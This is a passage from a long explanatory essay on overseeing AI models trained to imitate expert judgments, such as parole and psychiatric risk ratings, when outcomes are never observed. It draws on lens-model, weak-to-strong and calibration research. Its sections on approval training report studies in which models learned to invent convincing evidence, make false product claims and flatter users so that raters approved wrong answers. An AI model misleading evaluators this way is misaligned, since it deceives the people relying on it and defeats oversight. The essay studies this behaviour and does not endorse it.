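- rₐ is the judge's validity.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them. Researchers often call it consistency, although it also falls below 1 when a judge steadily follows a rule that no weighted sum can express.
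- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues as the world does.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the judge notices something valid that the weighted sums miss, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that isn't on the researcher's list.

The derivation starts by scaling the judgments, outcomes, predictions and remainders to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each outcome is then Rₑ times its prediction plus √(1 − Rₑ²) times its remainder, and each judgment has the same form with Rₛ in place of Rₑ. Multiplying an outcome by a judgment gives four terms. Two of these average to zero over all cases, because least-squares fitting leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the same cues. The averages of the other two are the terms in the equation.

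The model of the judge applies the judge's weights with no remainder. That makes Rₛ equal to 1 and removes the second term, so the model's validity is G·Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's validity shows that the model beats the judge when

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

The left side is what the judge loses by applying his own weights inconsistently, and the right side is what he gains from insights a weighted sum can't capture.

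A supervisor without outcomes can estimate Rₛ by fitting a formula to the judgments, but G, Rₑ and C all require outcomes. The supervisor can't check whether the inequality holds for a particular group of experts, so they have to rely on the results of such comparisons elsewhere. If the experts' weights point the wrong way, making G negative, a model of them will be wrong more consistently than they are.

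### Goldberg's clinicians

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg ran the best-known test in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He used personality test results that Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, each clearly diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient from least to most psychotic based on the patient's 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked both the ratings and the sum against the diagnoses. Weighted sums seemed unlikely to do well at this task, because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered.

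| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average | 0.33 |
| Average of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula derived from diagnoses | 0.44 |

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The left side of the inequality is then about 0.072 and the right side about 0.045, and the difference between them matches the rise from 0.28 to 0.31. The gain would have disappeared if C had been about 0.13. Twenty-five of the 29 models predicted better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still predicted better in 72% of the comparisons.

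Averaging the psychologists helped more than modeling one of them, and using the diagnoses helped more than either. The formula that scored 0.44 added three test scores and subtracted two others. Averaging all 29 psychologists raised Rₛ from 0.77 to 0.89, but raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from weighting errors that the psychologists shared. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that imitation also copies "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information".

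Goldberg proposed the method only for settings without outcomes, because where outcomes exist, a formula fitted to them does better than a model of the judge. But he had to test it in a setting that had outcomes, and he thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over to settings without them. This seems right for noise, since a lack of feedback gives people no reason to become more consistent. The assumption is less safe for G, because clinicians who sometimes learn a patient's final diagnosis have some chance to correct their weights, unlike a forensic psychiatrist who never learns the truth. Even in Goldberg's data, the "outcome" was a diagnosis made by other clinicians with more information.

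He also found no reliable way to pick out the best psychologists without using the diagnoses. Their consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse.

### How often the model wins

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of lens model research, covering 78 papers, 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average validity was 0.55. It would have been 0.64, the average value of G·Rₑ, if they had applied their own weights with perfect consistency.

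Most of these tasks were laboratory exercises, and in 186 of them the judges could learn over repeated trials. When they couldn't, their average validity was only 0.44. Karelaia and Hogarth also measured the models' validity on the same judgments used to set the models' weights, and they caution that a real test needs new cases.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, is a closer match to parole or psychiatric prognosis because it excludes studies that gave judges feedback on their accuracy. Across 49 tasks, the judges' average validity was 0.39 and the models' was 0.46. The models did much better than the judges in education (0.51 against 0.39), about the same in medicine (0.41 against 0.40) and slightly worse in business. Adjusting for measurement error raises the overall figures to 0.45 for judges and 0.62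 for models. But part of that adjustment treats the judges' inconsistency as measurement error, so the unadjusted figures are closer to what a user would see.

The model's advantage tends to be larger when the world is more predictable and the judge is less consistent, and smaller when the judge is an expert. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts use valid information the researchers didn't list or combine cues in useful ways. With the experts' average figures, the equation gives the model an advantage of only about 0.02.

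### How little the weights matter

A model of the judge could owe its success to the judge's knowledge or merely to its own consistency. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how he and Corrigan separated the two explanations. They built formulas with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every cue counted in the right direction. They made 10,000 such formulas for each dataset and also tried giving every cue the same weight. These are the validities for four of their five datasets:

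| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
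| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In every dataset but the fifth, random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, so the models gained nothing from how much importance the judges gave each cue. The fifth was a laboratory task in which people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade. There the models of the judges scored 0.89 and random weights scored 0.84. It was also the only task in which people learned the right answer after every trial. One dataset is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that people need feedback to learn good weights.

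Weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually give similar rankings. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, and the figure is higher if the cues are positively correlated. Choosing relevant cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction matter more, and Dawes thinks experts are good at both. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

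Whether a model of an expert outperforms the expert can also depend on how the cues are measured. Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%, the only published case Dawes knew of in which experts did better than such models. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80% of the firms correctly.

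A supervisor without outcomes can use an equal-weights formula as an alternative to an AI trained on thousands of decisions. Experts need only say which facts count and in which direction. In all five of Dawes's datasets, this formula did better than models fitted to the judges' decisions. But Dawes and Corrigan had made sure that the directions were right, and the formula does not correct a direction that everyone has wrong.

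### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose parole commissioners all rate one type of prisoner 3 points too high on a risk scale, and each rating also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. The mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25 for one commissioner's rating and 10 for the average of 16 commissioners' ratings. Averaging more ratings can't reduce it below 9.

An AI can get close to 9 even if no two commissioners ever rate the same prisoner. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average rating of similar cases. With enough prisoners of this type, each rated once, the noise averages out but the 3 points remain.

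Checking such an AI against new expert ratings would be misleading. Its prediction differs from a new rating only by the noise in that rating, so its mean squared difference from the experts is 16. A perfect AI, which gave the true risk every time, would score 25, and two commissioners would differ from each other by 32. The imitator therefore appears to be better than both a human colleague and a perfect AI. Using the average of 16 commissioners as the answer key widens the ratio between the two AIs' scores, with the imitator scoring 1 and the perfect AI 10.

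### Models that outperform their sources

A neural network can also learn the combinations of cues that contribute to C, because it isn't restricted to weighted sums. Suppose it has learned every regular pattern in an expert's decisions, and the expert had no information that the network lacks. The expert's validity is then the network's validity multiplied by the correlation between their judgments. If the network's validity is 0.5 and that correlation is 0.8, the expert's validity is 0.4. Under these assumptions, an expert with positive validity can't have higher validity than the network. An expert who interviews the prisoner may still do better if the network has only the file.

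In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in chess. They trained language models to predict the next move in human games, using only players rated below a certain level. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The result depended on temperature, the setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts a player in its data would. Near 0, it nearly always picks the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every expert is equally likely to have labeled any given case, a model that reproduces the mix of their answers can't beat the best expert, because its average score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature turns the mix into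 something like a majority vote, which can score higher than any of the experts.

Running an imitation model at a low temperature removes mistakes that are scattered across many moves, but makes the model repeat the most popular mistakes every time. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest are spread over a dozen bad ones, a model that matches how often players choose each move plays the best move 40% of the time, while a low-temperature model always plays it. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the first model makes it 60% of the time and the low-temperature model always does.

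Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model failed to improve on its sources. The moves of players rated up to 1500 were less varied, so there was less scattered error to remove. They also say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that are beyond human experts.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated experts to study other ways a model could outperform its sources. The experts wrote about a world of fictional people and places, and each believed many false things about it. When their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts answered over 80% of the questions correctly.

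People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so the researchers also looked for conditions under which a model could succeed even if the experts' errors weren't independent. It could succeed if the experts wrote more about what they knew than about what they didn't, because the correct answers then outnumbered the mistakes even when each expert knew very little. That condition seems realistic for text on the internet, where lawyers write much of the text about law. It is less realistic for parole records, because a commissioner has to decide every scheduled case, including the kinds he understands least.

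A model could also combine facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could answer alone, though this was harder. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. Combining facts helps only if some expert has each fact right, so it can't help if no parole commissioner knows how prisoners refused parole would have behaved.

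### Which errors a student inherits

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker one and becomes more accurate than it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Burns and colleagues trained GPT-2 on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. In some settings, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, but unlike many of them, it had learned the task from correct answers.

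What a student gains depends on which of its teacher's errors it can reproduce. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that fit a weighted sum to a fixed set of features. In the simplest version,

student's error = A + inherited error,

where every error is a mean squared error. A is what the student would get wrong even with perfect labels. The inherited error is the part of the teacher's error that the student's features can express, and the student filters out the rest. The student therefore beats its teacher exactly when the error it filters out is larger than A.

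In the parole example, a commissioner's error of 25 consists of 16 from noise, which the AI can filter out, and 9 from shared error. If the AI's features can express the shared error and A is 2, the AI's error will be 11. But the AI doesn't always inherit shared error. Suppose the commissioners overrate the risk of prisoners who seem nervous at the interview, and nothing in the file is related to nervousness. An AI that sees only the file can't reproduce that mistake. If they overrate the risk of prisoners with an old burglary conviction, the AI will copy the mistake in full, because the conviction is in the file. Giving an AI more information about each case can therefore improve its predictions but also make it copy more of the experts' prejudices.

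Li and Cai give an example in which the teachers' average error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. So knowing how accurate the experts are is not enough to predict how accurate their student will be.

Unlimited unlabeled cases don't solve the problem either. Li and Cai construct two situations that the supervisor can't tell apart, although the student is more accurate than a particular teacher in one and less accurate in the other. Comparing several teachers reveals where they differ but not the error they share. Correct labels do resolve the question, and the number needed to choose between teachers depends on how many teachers there are, not on the size of the student. This is encouraging only for a supervisor who can obtain some outcomes, perhaps a few dozen. The proofs cover only students of this simple kind, and the experiments use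 synthetic data.

The cases a teacher learned from may also differ from the cases it labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider misleading associations, such as the one between cows and grass in photographs. A classifier that relies on this association will mistake a cow in the desert for a camel. The paper's theory predicts that a student with enough labels will beat its teacher if unusual cases like this one are equally common in the data the teacher learned from and the data it labels. If they are more common in one than in the other, the student can fail to improve on its teacher even with unlimited labels. By analogy, psychiatrists who trained in a large city hospital might be poor teachers for an AI if they label cases from a rural clinic, even if they label many of them.

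Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. This works only if the student is right more often when it is more confident.

### What a pretrained model already knows

These results may seem too pessimistic about a large language model, which is trained on far more text than any parole commissioner has read. That text probably includes studies of reoffending, some of which followed released prisoners for years. If most commissioners overestimate the danger posed by some group, and criminologists have published evidence of this, the model may estimate that danger more accurately than the commissioners do, even before it is trained on their decisions.

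Theory supports part of this objection. Moniri and Hassani consider a task with an easy part, which is specific to the task, and a hard part, which is common to many tasks. They show that a student can learn the easy part from its teacher and keep what it learned in pretraining about the hard part, even if the teacher can't learn the hard part. Similarly, an AI might learn from a parole board which question to answer and how to use the rating scale, while relying on its own knowledge of how behavior changes with age. But the mathematical result is for small networks after a single training step, so it doesn't establish that this knowledge would survive thousands of steps.

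Moniri and Hassani also analyze *regularization*, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise. When teacher and student both use the standard penalty, the student can outperform a teacher whose penalty was too small, but never one whose penalty was right or too large. Here again, the student gains by removing noise that the teacher fit. A student with a penalty better suited to the task, perhaps because of its pretraining, can outperform even a teacher whose standard penalty was the right size.

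The outlook is worse when the labels contradict what the model has already learned. With enough labels and capacity, a model reaches the lowest possible training error by reproducing the experts' decisions, whatever it had learned before.

A simple calculation shows how the number of labels matters. Suppose pretraining has given a model the correct risk for some type of prisoner, and the training method treats that knowledge as worth *m* expert labels. If the experts' labels are too high by 3 points on average, then after *n* labels the model's expected estimate is too high by

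3n/(n + m).

With *m* at 100, the estimate is 0.6 points too high after 25 labels, 1.5 after 100 and 2.7 after 900. Real language models don't average so neatly, but more labels still help to remove the experts' noise while pulling the model further toward their shared error. Stopping early or penalizing large changes preserves more of what the model had already learned, including its errors.

Pretraining can supply better knowledge only if someone produced it and wrote it down. There are at least follow-up studies on whether people reoffended after release. But for judging what a defendant believed at the moment of a killing, the pretraining data probably includes the same textbooks and case reports that trained the psychiatrists, and these would contain their misconceptions too.

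To look for knowledge that training has overridden, a supervisor can keep a copy of the model from before it saw the experts' labels and give both versions the same cases. If the later version rates prisoners with old burglary convictions as much more dangerous than the earlier version does, the labels may have corrected a gap in its knowledge or taught it the board's prejudice. The supervisor can use the comparison to choose which prisoners to investigate, but still needs outcomes or independent research to find out which version is right.

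## Why confidence is a poor guide

When a model is trained on expert decisions, its confidence is highest where the experts most often agree. Experts who never learn outcomes can agree on a mistake, so when two versions of the model disagree about a prisoner, the more confident one is not necessarily more likely to be right.

### What passes for confidence

Suppose a hospital asks a language model whether a patient will become violent in the next six months. The model computes a probability for every word it might produce next, so a developer can read off, say, 70% for "yes" and 30% for "no", but someone who reads only the answer doesn't see these numbers. The answer may also state a certainty, such as "I am 90% sure", and its prose may sound assured, with specific reasons and no hedging. People can take any of these three for the model's confidence, and the three can differ.

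When a model is trained to copy experts, the probability it assigns to "yes" estimates how often experts would answer yes. The certainty it states is part of its text, so it estimates what an expert would write. Suppose nine in ten psychiatrists call a certain kind of patient dangerous, and each writes that he is 80% sure. A model that copies them well will assign "dangerous" a probability of 90% and write that it is 80% sure. Neither number is based on whether those patients turned out to be dangerous. The psychiatrists' 80% was probably too high, since people tend to be overconfident.

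Training on human approval can make the computed probability an unreliable guide even to how the experts voted. If 60% of raters prefer the answer "yes", a model gets the most approval by answering "yes" every time, so training pushes its computed probability of "yes" toward 100%. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, so a model that started at 60% will probably end up between 60% and 100%.

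### Calibrated to the experts, wrong about the patients

Suppose psychiatrists have judged 1,000 similar patients, one psychiatrist to each patient, and called 900 of them dangerous. About a third of the patients later become violent. A developer trains a model on the psychiatrists' labels using the standard penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives every patient in this group a probability *q* of being dangerous, its average penalty is

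−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q).

This is lowest when 0.9/*q* = 0.1/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.9. The formula does not include the patients' later behavior, and nothing in the training moves the model toward one third.

If the developer then checks the model against fresh labels from other psychiatrists, it will look perfectly calibrated, because they too will call about 90% of such patients dangerous. As a forecast of violence, it is too high by 57 percentage points. The mean squared error of three possible answers shows how misleading the check is:

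| Probability given to each patient | Error against psychiatrists' labels | Error against what patients did |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.22 |

A model that answered 50% every time would forecast violence much better than the imitator.

The model's confidence can mislead even when the psychiatrists are right. Suppose they all correctly put a patient's risk of violence at one third, and they call a patient dangerous when the risk is above one quarter. They will all say "dangerous", and the model will compute a probability near 100%. That number is a good estimate of the share of psychiatrists who would say "dangerous", but it is a mistake to read it as the chance of violence, which is one third. Asking experts for probabilities instead of verdicts avoids this confusion, though their probabilities can still all be wrong in the same way.

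The chance that clinicians will worry about a patient can be much higher than the chance that the patient will become violent. In a study by Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, only about half of the emergency patients who worried clinicians became violent. A model could have been right to be 95% sure that clinicians would worry about such a patient, but far too confident if it was equally sure that the patient would become violent.

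Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this result. For yes-or-no questions, it amounts to

|student's calibration error − teacher's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e⁻ᵈ).

Calibration error here is the average gap between the probabilities given and how often the event happens, and *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In the example, the teacher is the psychiatrists' vote share, with an error of 57 points. For a student that gives 85% instead of 90%, *d* is about 0.011 and the right-hand side is about 0.10, so the student's error must be at least 47 points, and it is 52. As the student's imitation becomes exact, *d* goes to zero and the student's error approaches the teacher's. Yao and colleagues tested the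 theory only on small, old language models, but the inequality doesn't depend on a model's size.

The computed probability is still useful for estimating whether experts would agree. If it is near 50%, they would probably split on the case, which is a good reason to get a second opinion. If it is near 100%, they would probably agree, including on cases where they all make the same mistake.

### Why recalibration needs outcomes

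Someone who knows the outcomes can easily correct a badly calibrated model. They collect the cases where the model gave a probability of about 90%, calculate how often the event happened, and use that figure instead. For the patients in the example, 90% would become 33%.

No method can do this without outcomes or an assumption that replaces them. Two hospitals could have identical patient files and psychiatrists' labels, and therefore identical models, but different rates of violence. Suppose a third of the patients in this group become violent at one hospital and 90% do at the other. Any correction calculated from the files, the labels and the model's answers will be the same at both hospitals, so it must be wrong for at least one.

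Making every prediction less extreme won't correct the model here, because it is on the wrong side of 50%. One common method is to divide the log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 2 turns 90% into 75%, and dividing by larger numbers brings it closer to 50%, but no positive number takes it below 50%. This method can help when a model's predictions are too extreme but on the right side of 50%.

A few outcomes can expose an error this large. If the hospital followed ten typical patients from the group and three became violent, it could reject the 90% figure, because if that figure were right, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1 in 100,000. Estimating the true risk to within 5 percentage points would take about 340 patients. Both checks require that the patients be typical of the group and that staff not treat them differently because of the prediction.

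### What approval training rewards

Approval training can make this worse, because a model can earn approval by being right or by being convincing. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are right, *a* the rate at which raters approve right answers, and *b* the rate at which they approve wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Making the model right 10 points more often raises overall approval by 3 points, while making raters 10 points more likely to approve its wrong answers raises it by 5. If raters can't tell right from wrong at all, they approve both at the same rate, and extra accuracy doesn't raise approval. Someone rating a five-year prognosis on the day it is written may be close to that position.

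Raters' preferences also matter. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without a new experiment, that raters also mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training removes the hedges that might have warned a reader. Outsiders often can't tell how noisy the ratings are, because most major papers on approval training don't report how far raters agreed, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

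*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on whether this kind of training misleads real people. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote computer programs, and students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers tried two reward models for the question task, one built for that task and one trained on general human preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for how people check code.

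| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general reward | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The wrong programs tended to pass the tests the students wrote and to be harder to read. Evaluators also became more likely to accept a wrong argument with complete confidence.

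In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this to bugs. They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, or a few hundred words, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage. When they reran one of the three settings with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose during training, but they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen's team replied that cutting texts short is common, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document.

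The criticism makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary training, where raters can often check an answer. But when no one learns the outcome, the flawed setup is closer to real conditions than the corrected one. A rater judging a prognosis, like a reward model that never saw the passage, lacks the information needed to check the answer, and in the rater's case no one can supply it. Still, missing information may not be enough to produce the effect. When the critics cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower than with full passages but didn't fall during training.

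Later experiments have found similar effects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings given right after each conversation, with another AI playing the customers. They trained a second on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. They then tested both assistants with 200 people.

| Assistant trained on | Rating right away (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
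|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Based on the immediate ratings alone, the two assistants would have seemed about equally good, but the first had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had a feature it lacked.

Simulated outcomes help because the simulator has no access to what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting what it says. But the simulator in this shop could rely on a list of each product's true features, and no such list exists for what a prisoner will do after release. A simulation could still remove the incentive to mislead the rater, but the model would then learn the simulator's mistakes about prisoners.

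*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval training made users more satisfied and the answers more misleading. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating. In a shopping test, the model produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied the extreme case, rewarding models only for changing a listener's beliefs. Approval training comes close to this when raters can't check what they read. In one test with a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

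### Trusting a model that agrees

People who can't check a model's answers still have to decide how far to rely on it. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomized experiments on how they decide. When people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them when they felt confident. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall performance.

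Trusting a model more the more often it agrees with one's confident judgments is sensible for people whose confident judgments are nearly always right. But if a clinician is right in only 60% of the cases she feels sure about, a perfect model will agree with her in 60% of them. A model trained to copy her colleagues might agree with her in 90%, and she would trust it more than the perfect one. This could easily happen, because clinicians' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy.

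Agreement from an AI can also inflate the confidence that people use as a guide. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with the help of an AI. When the AI gave them examples that fitted their guess, their confidence rose by 9.5 points on average and they discovered the rule less often. When the examples contradicted their guess, their confidence fell by 20.6 points. An ordinary GPT model with no instruction to agree raised confidence by 5.4 points, which was statistically equivalent to the effect of the AI that gave fitting examples.

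*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what feedback contributes. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with the others. In the fifth, it argued with every student for the wrong answer to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The researchers told some students the correct answer after each conversation.

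| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students who did not | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

With feedback, the AI's record made a large difference to how persuasive it was. Without feedback, the AI that had been wrong every time was more persuasive than the one that had been right, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which ended on the questions students were least sure of, both AIs persuaded students about 90% of the time.

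In that earlier experiment, students who had talked to the unreliable AI rated it as wrong more often than the others did, but they followed it just as much. In the first conversation, before the AI had a track record, it was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Some knowledge of a subject evidently helps people spot a bad argument, but it didn't lead the students to distrust the AI the next time. The AI in this study was instructed to mislead, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary assistants mislead people.

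### Professionals given flawed advice

Expertise protects people only partly. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians used written cases to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that advice from a standard AI model, with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If those figures held elsewhere, giving clinicians a model would lower their accuracy on average once the chance of bias exceeded about 28%.

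Showing clinicians what the model had based its prediction on, which might have helped them notice the bias, did not mitigate the harm. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians received such explanations and 231 did not.

Giving people time to investigate doesn't reliably help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that these answers were usually but not always right, and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Afterward, they were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The same was true of a second group paid $15 for each correct answer. A likely reason is that a wrong answer usually contains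 some true statements, and people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed one of them.

The participants were right about 74% of the time, and would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the AI. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that researchers should work without the AI, but the result suggests that seeing its answer first can keep a good researcher from doing as well as they would without it.

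The researchers knew the advice was bad because all of these experiments had answer keys. If a hospital's psychiatrists relied on a model for five-year prognoses, the hospital would see only that they agreed with it and felt sure, whether the model was biased or excellent.

### Training and changed displays

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question an AI that was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and the probabilities they gave were somewhat worse. Whether it is worth showing people the arguments depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. A supervisor who never learns the outcomes knows at most how serious the errors are.

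Giving people a list of things to check was less successful. Half of the freelancers in the main study received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They did no better than the rest, and those in the first group recruited did slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Redesigned displays can even increase misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a new display for reviewing an AI's work on web tasks, which showed what the task required and what the AI had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the AI was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in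 accuracy.

Practice has shown more promise, in a setting much closer to parole or psychiatric prognosis. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) describes a randomized online experiment on screening reports of child maltreatment, where no recorded outcome cleanly matches both what the AI predicts and what the screeners want to know. Novices practiced making decisions with the help of an AI's predictions. They came to disagree with the AI in much the same way as experienced workers, often because the written account of a case contained information the AI hadn't been given, which is a good reason to overrule it. But the experiment measured success by how closely the novices resembled experienced workers, so if those workers share an error about which families are dangerous, the novices may have learned it too.

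## Recovering outcomes from past decisions and trials

Nobody can observe how a prisoner who was denied release would have behaved outside, but researchers can often learn a good deal about such prisoners as a group. Other judges may have released similar people, and occasionally an accident or a deliberate trial lets researchers follow people who were rejected.

### How much the missing outcomes matter

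Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners and releases 600, of whom 120 reoffend. The rate among released prisoners is 20%. The rate for all 1,000 depends on the 400 who stayed in prison. If none of them would have reoffended, it is 12%, and if all of them would have, it is 52%. In general, if the board releases a share *r* of prisoners and a share *y* of those reoffend, the rate for everyone lies between

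ry and ry + (1 − r).

The width of this range is 1 − *r*, the share of prisoners refused. Collecting a million cases instead of a thousand would still leave it 40 points wide.

Now suppose an AI would also have released 600 people: 500 whom the board released and 100 whom it refused. Of the 500, 80 reoffended. The AI's total would be between 80 and 180 reoffenders, compared with the board's 120. The AI does better if fewer than 40 of the other 100 would have reoffended. The supervisor can't observe that number, but knows which 100 people the comparison depends on.

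A common statistical correction is to give extra weight to released prisoners who resemble the refused ones. If the board releases one in five prisoners of some type, each one released counts as five. This goes wrong if the board acted on information that isn't in the file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that it also fails for any type of case that experts always reject, because there are no accepted cases to weight.

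De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the experts' decision as the true outcome wherever experts reject nearly every case of a type. They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It made little difference to the model's measured accuracy, probably because few calls were of a type that staff almost always rejected. The method assumes that experts who agree are right, so it would record any error they share as the true outcome. They left that problem for later work.

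### Using lenient judges

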